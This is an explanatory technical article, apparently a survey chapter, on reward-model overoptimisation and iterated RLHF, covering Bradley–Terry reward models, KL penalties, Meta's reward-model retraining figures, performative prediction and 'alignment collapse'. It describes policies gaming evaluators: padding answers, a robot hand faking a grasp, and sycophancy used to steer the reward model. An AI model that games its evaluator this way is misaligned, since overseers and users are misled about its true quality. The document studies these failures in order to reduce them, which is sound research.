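# Evaluators that change along with the search: retraining, adversarial training and human checks

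## Why an evaluator must change when the search moves

Many AI systems improve by search. A program produces candidate outputs, an *evaluator* scores them, and the program moves towards those that scored well. The candidates may be answers to a question, pieces of code or designs for other programs. The search may be a long training run that adjusts a language model over thousands of steps, or it may just draw a hundred answers from a model and keep the best one. The evaluator can be a trained model, a written list of criteria, a program that checks answers, a benchmark or a person.

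People want a search to find results of high true quality, such as answers that help the person who asked or proofs that are sound. They usually cannot measure true quality directly, or cannot measure it often enough, so the evaluator's score serves as a *proxy*, a measurable number that stands in for it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls the score that guides training "at best a proxy objective".

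Proxies tend to fail when a search optimises them hard. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In machine learning the failure is called *overoptimisation*, where further optimisation raises the proxy score while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in a simulation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large model's score to represent true quality, trained smaller models to imitate its judgements, and searched for outputs that the smaller models scored highly. As the search went on, the large model's score first rose and then fell.

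Developers can respond by stopping the search early, keeping it close to its starting point, or changing the evaluator as the search proceeds.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

The best-known trained evaluator is the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then sample two answers to each of many prompts, ask a person which is better, and train the reward model on these choices. Finally, they adjust the language model to make answers with high reward-model scores more likely. The language model being adjusted is called the *policy*. It is a distribution over outputs, which means that for each prompt it produces some answers often and others rarely.

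People supply choices, but the policy needs a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula gives 50% for equal scores, about 73% for a lead of 1 and about 95% for a lead of 3. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people made as probable as possible under the formula. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the penalty for each pair as the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's choice. The penalty is about 0.05 when the model ranks a pair correctly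 by a margin of 3 and about 3.05 when it ranks the pair the wrong way round by the same margin, so confident mistakes cause most of the changes to the model.

This procedure uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the scores as fixed only up to a shift for each prompt. A high score therefore means little on its own. The reward model also scores any text, even text unlike anything in its training pairs, and we can't tell from the score alone that it is a guess.

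### How far a search has moved

The *search distribution* is the range of outputs that the search produces at a given time, with their frequencies. It has to move, since a search that kept producing the same outputs would achieve nothing. The standard measure of how far it has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(new, old) = sum over all outputs y of new(y) × log( new(y) / old(y) )

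Here new(y) is the probability of output y under the current policy and old(y) is its probability under the original one. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on outputs that the original rarely produced. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If every output the new policy produces were e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as under the original, the divergence would be exactly one nat. Keeping the best of n answers moves the distribution by log n − (n − 1)/n nats. That is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000, so generating 60 times as many answers adds only about 4 nats.

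Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the score to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues describe this as a way to keep the policy near the outputs on which the reward model was trained. But the divergence measures how far the policy has moved, regardless of direction. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can move a long way without affecting either the proxy score or true quality, while a small, targeted change could alter its behaviour a great deal. In their experiments, the penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping early. It restrains the search but does not make the evaluator more accurate on unfamiliar outputs.

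### Why an early check says little about later outputs

Developers mostly judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of outputs that it ranks in the true order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy relative to a particular distribution of pairs. A benchmark uses one distribution, but training applies the reward model to another, the current policy's own outputs. When the two differ substantially, the benchmark figure can be misleading.

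Figures from Meta suggest how large the drop can be. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta retrained the reward model as new batches of human choices came in. The version trained on data up to September 2024 correctly ranked 72.5% of pairs from that month's batch, but only 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% of pairs from the October, November and December batches, where chance is 50%. The September check would therefore have overstated the model's December accuracy by 15 percentage points. A version trained on all four batches scored between 73.5% and 75.4% on each. Users and the product changed between batches along with the policy, so the search alone may not account for the whole drop.

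The same project ran into overoptimisation with real users. By the reward model's reckoning, version 12 of the chat model won 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, well above the 50–65% typical of successful versions. In a live test, depth of engagement, which Meta was trying to raise, fell by 2.9%. (Engagement is itself a proxy for whatever people get out of these conversations, but it was the target that the reward model stood in for.)

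Some evaluators remain reliable when the search moves. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a run in which a small language model trained for 100 steps against a judge model's estimates of whether its answers were correct. The researchers checked all 25,600 answers against an answer key that the judge could not access. Throughout the run, the judge's average score underestimated the trained model's true accuracy by 0.04 to 0.06. This was a fairly mild test, because the run lasted only 100 steps and used questions with known answers.

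Developers cannot tell from the original benchmark result which of these situations to expect. Someone has to test the evaluator again on the search's current outputs, a step called *revalidation*.

Revalidation has to check for more than wrong rankings. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes high scores for behaviour that nobody wanted, new kinds of output that the scoring system does not cover, and scores so close together that they no longer separate better from worse. The last problem can happen even when every score is correct. If every answer deserves and gets nine out of ten, the search cannot use the scores to choose between them.

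### An invented example: the length of an answer

In this invented example, the true quality of an answer depends only on its length L, in sentences. Quality equals L up to 10 sentences and 20 − L beyond that, so the best answer has 10 sentences. The search can produce answers of 0 to 18 sentences, raters report true quality without error, and the evaluator can fit only a straight line.

At first the policy writes answers of 2 to 8 sentences, and the line "score = L", where L is the number of sentences, fits them perfectly. The evaluator's accuracy on fresh pairs from the same range is 100%, and a million more labels from that range would not change it. Because the evaluator has learned to score longer answers higher, the search moves to answers of 18 sentences, where the score is 18 but true quality is 2. For lengths between 10 and 18, the evaluator ranks every pair backwards.

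Now suppose the developers notice, collect labels on the answers of 12 to 18 sentences that the policy has begun to write, and retrain the evaluator on those alone. The new line, 20 − L, again fits the labels perfectly. The evaluator now rewards shorter answers, so the search moves to an empty answer, which scores 20 but is worth nothing. The developers are worse off than before they retrained, even though their new labels were accurate. Another round of retraining on short answers alone would restore the first line and send the search back towards 18 sentences.

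A straight line still fails when it is fitted to the old and new labels together. With equal numbers of labels at each length, the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other, so the best line is flat. The evaluator also has to be able to bend. With one bend and both sets of labels, it follows L on one side and 20 − L on the other, and the two segments meet at 10, a length for which nobody had collected a label.

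| Lengths in the training data | Shape of evaluator | Learned score | Where the search ends | Score there | True quality there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | straight line | L | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| 12–18 | straight line | 20 − L | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 2–8 and 12–18 | straight line | 5 at every length | nowhere in particular | 5 | depends on where it started |
| 2–8 and 12–18 | line with one bend | rises to 10, then falls | 10 | 10 | 10 |

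Length is a realistic example. Gao and colleagues also use it as a hypothetical illustration, and add in a footnote that they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), traces the habit to raters, who often take length as a sign of thoroughness. The reward model learns this association, and the policy learns to pad its answers.

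### What every scheme depends on

The example turns on three things: fresh labels, memory of old cases, and an evaluator able to represent the truth.

Labels for outputs of 2 to 8 sentences could not have shown, however they were used, that quality starts to fall at 10. The evaluator needs labels for the outputs the search is producing now. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) reports that an evaluator gained more from training on the current policy's outputs, and that further training on the original policy's outputs could make it worse. Ackermann and colleagues partly avoid the need for new labels by retraining the reward model on its old pairs, with more weight on those the current policy would be likely to produce. This improved results in their tests on summaries and chatbot answers. However, it can only work if the old data contain something resembling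 the new outputs, and in the invented case they contain no outputs of 15 sentences.

The second evaluator in the example was not trained on the earlier data. Meta kept every earlier batch in its reward models' training data, and the December version did slightly better on September's pairs than the September version had.

It is less obvious why the evaluator must be able to represent the truth, and Ackermann and colleagues give the general argument. If some setting of the reward model reproduced human judgement exactly, that setting would be the best fit whichever outputs were labelled. Otherwise, the best fit depends on the outputs, so the best reward model for the starting policy is generally not the best one for a later policy, even with unlimited labels on early outputs. Real reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, but human judgement is also far more complicated than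 a single peak, and the researchers assume that reward models generally cannot match it exactly. In a toy demonstration with a very small network, the reward model was accurate around the starting policy but, as expected, became less accurate as the policy moved, and true reward rose for a while and then declined.

### The schemes and the question

Developers have tried several ways to meet these needs. In iterated RLHF, they repeatedly collect new human choices on the current policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Others revise rubrics (written lists of weighted criteria) or verifiers (programs or models that accept or reject an answer) during training. For instance, *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) switches to improving the rubric when the policy's scores stay saturated. Adversarial training uses a model to find outputs that fool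 the evaluator, then trains the evaluator on them. In searches where AI agents rewrite themselves or other agents, developers may periodically replace the benchmark or judge. Some schemes have people label outputs, or correct or overrule the automatic score, as the search runs.

In all of these schemes the evaluator changes, and the policy adapts to each new version as it did to the last. Wang and colleagues warn that the policy and evaluator may converge on shared blind spots. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ask whether retraining in rounds resolves overoptimisation, only postpones it, or keeps it coming back in different forms. The same question applies to every scheme, because the evaluator may keep pace with the search so that true quality rises, or the two may keep adapting to each other without improving it.

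## Retraining a reward model in rounds

Iterated RLHF is the most direct response to a reward model that misjudges unfamiliar answers, and large companies have used it to build chat models since at least 2022.

### One round, step by step

Each round starts with a policy, a set of prompts and the preference data from earlier rounds. The original policy is the instruction-following model, not yet optimised against any reward model. In Wolf and colleagues' algorithm, round k then has seven steps.

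1. The policy from round k − 1 writes two answers to each prompt.
2. People choose the better answer in each pair. In a simulation, a gold reward model (a larger model whose scores play the part of true quality) makes the choice.
3. Developers combine the new pairs with the old ones. They can keep everything, keep a sample of fixed size, or discard the old pairs.
4. They train a new reward model on the combined pairs, starting from the same saved model in every round.
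5. They decide which score the policy will optimise. It can be the new reward model's score alone or a combination with the scores of earlier reward models.
6. They choose a starting policy, which can be the original, the one from the last round, or a blend.
7. They optimise that policy against the score, usually with a KL penalty, and use the result to write the answers in round k + 1.

Step 2 is the expensive one, which is the attraction of reweighting old labels, as Ackermann and colleagues do.

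The reward model in round k learns from answers by the policy of round k − 1 and then scores a policy that is moving away from those answers. Because the reward model is always about one round behind, its accuracy depends heavily on how far the policy moves in each round.

### From Atari games to chat models

Researchers were collecting labels throughout training before chat models existed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. While a program practised against the current reward model, the system sent people pairs of recent clips, each one or two seconds long, and they picked the better one. The reward model meanwhile trained on all the comparisons so far.

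The researchers also tried a version that collected all its labels at the start of training, using simulated labels based on the games' real scores, and it did badly. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played very long rallies that repeated the same moves. The reward model had captured only part of what counts in the game, and the program maximised that part.

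In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) proposed retraining the reward model in rounds, which they called "iterated online RLHF". Their reward models were less reliable at higher scores, which they attributed to a lack of training pairs in that range. To get more such pairs, they had the best available policy write the answers for the next batch of comparisons, since it should produce high-scoring answers.

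Their first results favoured the retrained models, but those models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. They therefore ran a controlled experiment with two policies of 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), each trained with a reward model that had learned from about 44,000 comparisons. One reward model learned only from answers by early models. The other learned from an even mixture of those answers, the best of several answers as ranked by a reward model, and answers by policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. Since both reward models had the same number of labels, this is good evidence that labelling newer answers helps in itself.

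Crowdworkers' preferences still did not match the retrained reward models' predictions. The final reward model ranked 74% of pairs correctly when early models had written the answers, 70% when the answers were the best of several, and 67% when they came from RLHF policies. Bai and colleagues attributed the decline to the difficulty of telling good answers apart.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of an earlier chat model, has figures that fit this explanation. Its helpfulness reward model matched people's preferences on 80.7% of pairs where they rated one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% where they rated the difference negligible or were unsure. If a better policy writes more pairs in which both answers are good, each label in a later round will probably improve the reward model less.

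Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2. To keep the reward model accurate on the latest policy's answers, it collected human comparisons of answers in weekly batches, over a million in total. Meta trained the third version only on answers sampled from the second, and it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. *Llama 2* says this solved the problem but gives no figures.

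### How much k rounds should gain

Gao and colleagues worked out what retraining should achieve if their results for a single round also held for later ones. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the gold reward model's score followed the curve

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. They found this form by trying different curves on their data, so it is a description and has no theory behind it. Roughly speaking, a reflects how much each unit of distance improves the answers, and b reflects how quickly the reward model's errors catch up as the answers become unfamiliar. The square root is convenient because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in line with the steps themselves.

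Now divide the total distance d into k equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each one. Each round covers a distance of d/k and gains

(d/k) (a − b log(d/k))

Adding up k of these gains gives

R(d) = d (a − b log d + b log k)

Retraining therefore adds b × d × log k to the final score.

The sum assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, so that the reward model in round four is as good a guide from its new starting point as the first was from the original policy. It also assumes that distances add up, so that four moves of 5 take the policy a distance of 20 from where it began. KL divergences do not add up this way. Four moves of 5 are 25 nats each, or 100 nats in total, but a single distance of 20 is 400 nats.

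To find the peak, set the slope of the curve to zero:

a − b log d + b log k − b = 0, so d = k × exp(a/b − 1)

The score at that point is b × d. Both the distance to the peak and the score there are proportional to k. With four rounds, true quality still eventually falls, but only after the policy has moved four times as far as it would with one. The table uses invented constants, a = 1 and b = 0.3.

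| Rounds | Distance at the peak | Score at the peak | Score at d = 20 | Distance at which the score is back to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 28 |
| 2 | 20.6 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 56 |
| 4 | 41.2 | 12.4 | 10.3 | 112 |

At a distance of 20, a search with a single reward model is well past its peak, and its score has fallen by about a third. With four rounds, the score is five times as high and still rising with distance. At this distance, each doubling of the number of rounds adds 4.2 to the score, so going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two.

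Taken literally, the formula overestimates the gains. If developers stopped every round at a distance of 10.3, the total would rise by 3.1 per round forever. Very short rounds would gain even more per unit of distance, because the curve is infinitely steep at d = 0. Gao and colleagues say that the curve probably does not hold near zero, and that the result for k rounds can hold only up to some maximum k. They left finding that limit and testing the assumptions to later research.

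The derivation also assumes that each round starts where the last one stopped, so the formula doesn't describe training that restarts the policy each round. Bai and colleagues trained a new policy in each round, and *Llama 2* describes starting every RLHF version from the base model. A policy that restarts has to cover the whole distance again in a single round, although its reward model has now learned from answers along the way.

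### Errors that new labels leave in place

In the formula, log k multiplies b but not a. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to patterns that hold in the training data but fail outside it, as in the invented example where longer answers were better only up to 10 sentences. Retraining addresses such errors because it widens the range of answers the reward model learns from.

Retraining does less about noise. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus a random error. A search for high scores will find some answers that are good and some whose errors happen to be large and positive. If quality and error both follow normal distributions, the share of a proxy gain that is real equals the variance of true quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. When the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. New labels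 add new noise. In one experiment at Meta, Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair. A trained reward model agreed with about 71% of the unanimous verdicts, but only about 60% of verdicts drawn at random from one of the three. Keeping the labels from every round should average out some of this noise. The formula misses this improvement because it holds a constant.

Some features correlate with quality without causing it. For example, well-informed people may write longer answers, but padding an answer does not make it better informed. Retraining may correct a reward model that favours such features, because once the policy starts to pad its answers, raters see the padded answers and can mark them down if they recognise the padding. Gao and colleagues, however, expect this kind of error to look much like noise in their curves, which would mean that retraining could not correct it.

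More rounds of retraining will not help when raters do not recognise the problem. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The same people, labelling from the same camera view, would repeat the mistake. Simulated experiments cannot detect this, because they define true quality as the gold reward model's score. Gao and colleagues also did not expect their experiments to show what happens when a policy actively manipulates its evaluator, because they thought their models were too weak for that. They warned that their curves might not hold for stronger models.

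### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf and colleagues ran the experiment that Gao and colleagues had left undone. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million in the main experiments and 160 million in others. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied preferences on 1,000 instructions per round. They optimised the policy for 6,000 steps in each of four rounds and checked it every 300 steps on 2,000 instructions not used in training. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds (starting conditions) and one with four. A run of four rounds took about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor, and scoring the results with the gold reward model took another 18 hours.

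The first round showed severe overoptimisation, with the gold score collapsing below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original kept their gold scores above zero even at high divergences, however the researchers had combined the data. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round, although for most methods the gains became smaller after the third round.

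To see which parts of the procedure mattered, the researchers varied steps 3, 5 and 6 of the algorithm.

They compared keeping all the preference data, drawing a sample of constant size from all rounds, and using only the latest batch. Keeping all the data gave the best gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling did slightly better than using only the latest batch. Allowing the sample to repeat prompts made little difference.

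The score can come from the latest reward model alone or from a combination of all the reward models so far: their average score, their lowest score, or the score from a single model made by averaging their weights. With reward models of 70 million parameters, neither averaging the scores nor averaging the weights clearly beat using the latest model alone. At 160 million, the average score and the lowest score both worked much better, and by round four they came close to the results from keeping all the data. However, both require running every reward model during training, so the amount of computation grows with each round.

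The choice of starting policy had the largest effect. Restarting from the original policy in every round was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round often kept the damage from it. After they overoptimised again in the second round, their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers after prolonged optimisation, which left little for later rounds to learn from. Blending the weights of the last policy with those of its own starting point gave steady improvement on average, particularly with the larger reward model, but it could not repair the runs that had overoptimised badly.

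The formula's derivation assumes that each round continues from the last, but that option failed in the simulation. The weak point seems to be the assumption that a and b are constant, because a policy that has lost its variety cannot gain as much from a new reward model as the original policy could. Restarting avoids this damage but also discards any useful progress the last policy had made, and the researchers say this limits what restarting can achieve.

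Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every design. Average scores don't show all of it, because training pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring answers, and a reward model can be accurate on average but inaccurate on those. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is close to zero when two distributions match. In every round, the distributions first moved closer together, then drifted apart again as the policy moved further from its starting point. They drifted apart fastest in the first round.

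### Newer labels, more labels and old labels

Most of the benefit of keeping all the data may come from its quantity rather than from including old cases. By the fourth round, the reward model trained on everything had four times as many pairs as the others. Comparing sampling from all rounds with using only the latest batch is a fairer test of whether old data helps, since both give the reward model the same number of pairs. In that comparison, the advantage of including old data was small.

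Some of the early improvement that Wolf and colleagues saw may be what any reward model gains when its small first dataset doubles in size. They started with 1,000 comparisons, and when they kept all the data, the total reached 2,000 in the second round. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Wolf and colleagues used different models and training settings, so that threshold may not carry over, but their first reward model was probably weak.

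Even so, the amount of data does not explain all of the improvement. In the version that used only the latest batch, the reward model had no more data in round four than in round one, and the policy still did much better. Similarly, in the experiment by Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with newer answers although both datasets were the same size.

### From a small simulation to people and large models

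A small policy may be an acceptable stand-in for a large one. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, though they compared only these two sizes. Reward model size matters more, since larger reward models can be optimised against further before the gold score falls. The rankings of methods for combining reward models had already begun to change between 70 million and 160 million parameters, so they are a poor guide to systems a thousand times larger.

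The simulation also optimized its policies harder than developers usually do. Its KL penalty coefficient was 0.0001, while *Llama 2* reports 0.005 for its larger models and 0.01 for its smaller ones, and also reports early stopping based on held-out prompts. These coefficients are only roughly comparable because reward scales differ between projects. Still, a developer who stops early may never reach the collapse beyond 200 nats.

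Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested retraining at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter policy. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices. It sampled each choice from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the better answer did not always win, as with people. The researchers compared methods by how well the policy did after the same number of choices, up to 200,000.

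In the baseline, the original policy wrote every pair. In the periodic method, the latest policy wrote the pairs, and the researchers retrained after every 25,600 choices. Each time, they kept all the earlier data and restarted both the reward model and the policy, the combination that had worked best for Wolf and colleagues. The periodic method did much better than the baseline with the same number of labels. The smaller study couldn't make this comparison because it had no version that spent all its labels on the original policy's answers.

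Asghari and colleagues also updated both models after every 64 choices, or more than 3,000 tiny rounds in total. The formula would predict very large gains from this. They report that earlier algorithms of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number to every training signal, so that each update made the sampled answers slightly more likely than it otherwise would. They then used an ensemble of reward estimates and chose the pairs on which the estimates disagreed most. With both changes, fewer than 20,000 choices gave the same performance as 200,000 in the baseline.

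These results are better evidence about the best policy that retraining can produce than about overoptimisation. The researchers saved the baseline policy at intervals and kept the version with the highest win rate, as judged by the simulator that had supplied the labels. The periodic method followed the same training procedure. The comparison therefore leaves out any decline later in a run. Few developers would have the resources to check every saved version against true quality.

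The best recent evidence from people comes from the Meta project that Nie and colleagues describe, which used a chat model with 70 billion parameters. The table shows how often the reward models agreed with people on each new batch, before and after retraining on data that included that batch. In the fixed conversations, raters judged replies in existing chats. In the live conversations, they chatted with the model and judged its replies as they went.

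| New batch (2024) | Fixed conversations, before | Fixed conversations, after | Live conversations, before | Live conversations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

Each retraining fitted the reward model to the latest data, but it performed poorly again on the next batch. In live conversations, its performance was close to chance each time. Its results before retraining in December were slightly better than in earlier months, but one month is not enough to show that it had started to generalise.

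The chat model nevertheless improved on engagement, the measure Meta cared about. Of the eight versions Meta released after the public launch, seven increased both the breadth and the depth of engagement in week-long live tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth for version 14 and 18.2% in depth for version 11 (the project's summary gives 19.4% as the highest gain in depth). The exception was version 12, the failure described earlier, which had shown warning signs before its live test. The reward model strongly preferred it on prompts from users, but preferred it in only 43.7% of comparisons on prompts from internal testers.

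Meta responded by limiting how much it optimised the model in each round. It now aims for a reward-model win rate of about 60% over the previous version and treats anything above 65% as a sign of overoptimisation. In terms of the formula, this stops each round before the peak. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again.

Meta did not run a parallel series with a frozen reward model, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from retraining. Other things changed too, such as the introduction of image generation in version 9, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. In a live test, Nie and colleagues compared training the same model on prompts from the latest version's conversations with training it on prompts from older versions' conversations. The recent prompts led to 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth, but the test did not isolate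 the value of recent labels.

### Whether the rounds settle down

Ideally, retraining would eventually stop changing the reward model. Developers would optimise a policy against the reward model, collect labels on the new answers, retrain, and get the same reward model back. Wolf and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, a term from research on predictions that influence the data they are later tested on. A stable reward model would still be accurate on the answers of the policy trained against it, so that policy would not have overoptimised it.

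Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges quickly on a single stable model if three conditions hold: the training loss is smooth, it is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally breaks the third condition. Large neural networks also fail the convexity condition.

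The invented example about answer length shows why the third condition matters. With a straight-line evaluator, the search goes to 18 sentences if the line slopes even slightly upwards and to zero if it slopes even slightly downwards, so a tiny difference in the labels can move the policy from one extreme to the other. A strong KL penalty would reduce the problem, because the best policy under the penalty changes gradually as the scores change. The evaluator with one bend settles, because new labels at 10 sentences match its score.

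However, stability is a weaker property than accuracy. A stable reward model has to be right about the answers its own policy writes, but it may undervalue better answers that the policy never produces and nobody labels.

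## How the policy shapes its evaluator's next training data

Each new reward model learns from answers that the policy wrote, so anything the policy has stopped writing is missing from the new data. Each reward model therefore affects the data that developers later use to correct it. The formula for k rounds leaves this effect out because it treats every round as a repeat of the first.

### When retraining settles down

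*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the exact form of the convergence conditions mentioned above. The theory covers many kinds of prediction. In one example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. In RLHF, θ would be the reward model, and D(θ) would be the labelled answers of a policy trained against it. *Repeated retraining* fits each new model to the data that the last one produced:

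θ(next) = the setting with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ(last))

A *stable point* is a model that this step returns unchanged. Whether retraining reaches one depends on three numbers. The *sensitivity*, s, limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The *strong convexity*, γ, is the least curvature of the loss, so a high γ means that the data pin down the best model firmly. The *smoothness* constant, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that a round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most s × β/γ. If

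s < γ/β

then this factor is below one, and retraining converges on a single stable point from any start.

In the paper's simplest example, the model is a single number θ, a guess at an outcome that equals 1 + sθ. The loss is squared error, for which β and γ are equal, so the threshold is s = 1. Each retraining replaces θ with the outcome it produced, 1 + sθ.

| Sensitivity s | Guesses, starting from 0 | Stable point | Distance to it |
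|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, … | 2 | halves every round |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, … | none | – |
| 1.5 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, … | −2 | grows by half every round |

A stable point exists in the last row too, but retraining moves away from it unless it starts there.

The condition guarantees convergence, but some loops converge without meeting it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that kept retraining a credit model on 18,357 people, who adjusted three of their ten recorded features to look safer. Retraining converged when people responded weakly to the model, but not when they responded strongly. A version in which the bank took one small training step per round also converged when responses were weak, although every response strength they tested was above the theoretical limit for that version.

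In RLHF, how sensitive the policy's answers are to changes in the reward model depends largely on how hard developers optimise the policy in each round. Meta's ceiling on the reward-model win rate should lower this sensitivity, because a small change in the reward model can then change the answers less. Keeping old data should also help. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites work in which fresh or accumulated real data stabilised models trained repeatedly on generated text.

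The theory is harder to apply to neural networks because it measures distance between parameters, and two networks with very different parameters can give the same predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats the data as depending on the model's predictions rather than its parameters.

### A stable evaluator can still be wrong

Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that a stable model need not be the one with the lowest loss. In a version with invented numbers, a forecaster announces that the chance of heads is 50% + θ, and the announcement changes the real chance to 70% + θ/4. The only stable forecast is 76.7%, because announcing it makes the real chance 76.7%. But a forecast of 90% has a lower average squared error (0.170 against 0.179), even though the real chance is then only 80%. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which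 reduces the error by more than the 10-point miss adds.

Low prediction error isn't a safe goal for an evaluator that affects its own data, because a reward model chosen for low error might push the policy towards answers that are easy to judge.

The other problem is that some answers never get labeled. Suppose plain answers are worth 5 and worked examples are worth 8, but the reward model gives them 5 and 3. The policy writes only plain answers, raters confirm they are worth 5, and retraining changes nothing. Lenders face the same problem because they only find out whether an applicant repays if they make the loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that when labels exist only for accepted cases, retraining on those cases can go wrong and lose its guarantee of reaching a stable point.

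Even this assumes the evaluator can fit the outputs it sees. An evaluator too simple to represent true quality can do harm in a less obvious way. In another invented example, each output is a number y, and its true quality is 13 − (y − 1)², so the best output is 1. The evaluator's score is w × y, where w is the only thing it can learn. The policy maximises this score minus a penalty of y²/2, which stands in for the KL penalty, so it always produces y = w.

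At the starting value w = 1, the policy produces the best possible output, worth 13, but the evaluator scores it at 1. An honest rater reports 13, so the developers raise w a little, and the policy moves past the best output. They keep raising w as long as the score is below the true quality. They stop at w = 3, where the output is 3 and both its score and its true quality are 9. The evaluator is right about the only output the policy now produces, so more labels would not change it, but it is still wrong by 10 points about the output the policy started with.

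### Alignment collapse

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, proved a more general form of this result. In their setting, the evaluator can only fit a straight line, while true quality has a single peak. Under certain conditions on the step size and penalties, the policy moves only along the direction in which the first evaluator pointed, passes the best point in that direction and settles beyond it.

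They call the general failure *alignment collapse*. The policy exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting data fails to correct them or makes them worse. They model iterated RLHF as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads by producing outputs, and the reward model follows by fitting them. A leader should take the follower's response into account, but standard RLHF adjusts the policy as if the reward model were fixed, and they trace the collapse to this omission.

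To find the missing part, Gauthier and colleagues calculated how the policy's objective changes when the reward model is allowed to respond. The result is equivalent to training against an adjusted reward:

adjusted reward(y) = r(y) + g · I(y)

r(y) is the current score. I(y) is the *influence* of output y, meaning the direction and amount by which the reward model's parameters would shift if y had slightly more weight in its training data. The vector g is the direction of parameter change that most increases the average score of the policy's outputs. The second term, which standard training omits, is positive when training the reward model on y would raise the policy's scores and negative when it would lower them.

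In the invented example, the term can raise the output's true quality from 9 to about 12.9. After full retraining on an output y, the evaluator's score for y equals y's true quality. A policy that maximises this later score, minus the same penalty, therefore produces y = 2/3.

This works for a fairly general reason. Suppose a reward model is trained on squared error and can shift all its scores up or down together. After retraining, its average score on the policy's answers equals their average label, so maximising the later score means maximising the average label. (Training on pairs fixes only differences between scores, so the same equality does not carry over directly.) The method is therefore only as good as the labels. Gauthier and colleagues describe sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model into overestimating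 it. If raters reward flattery, maximising the later score will not remove it.

### Penalising outputs that the evaluator overvalues

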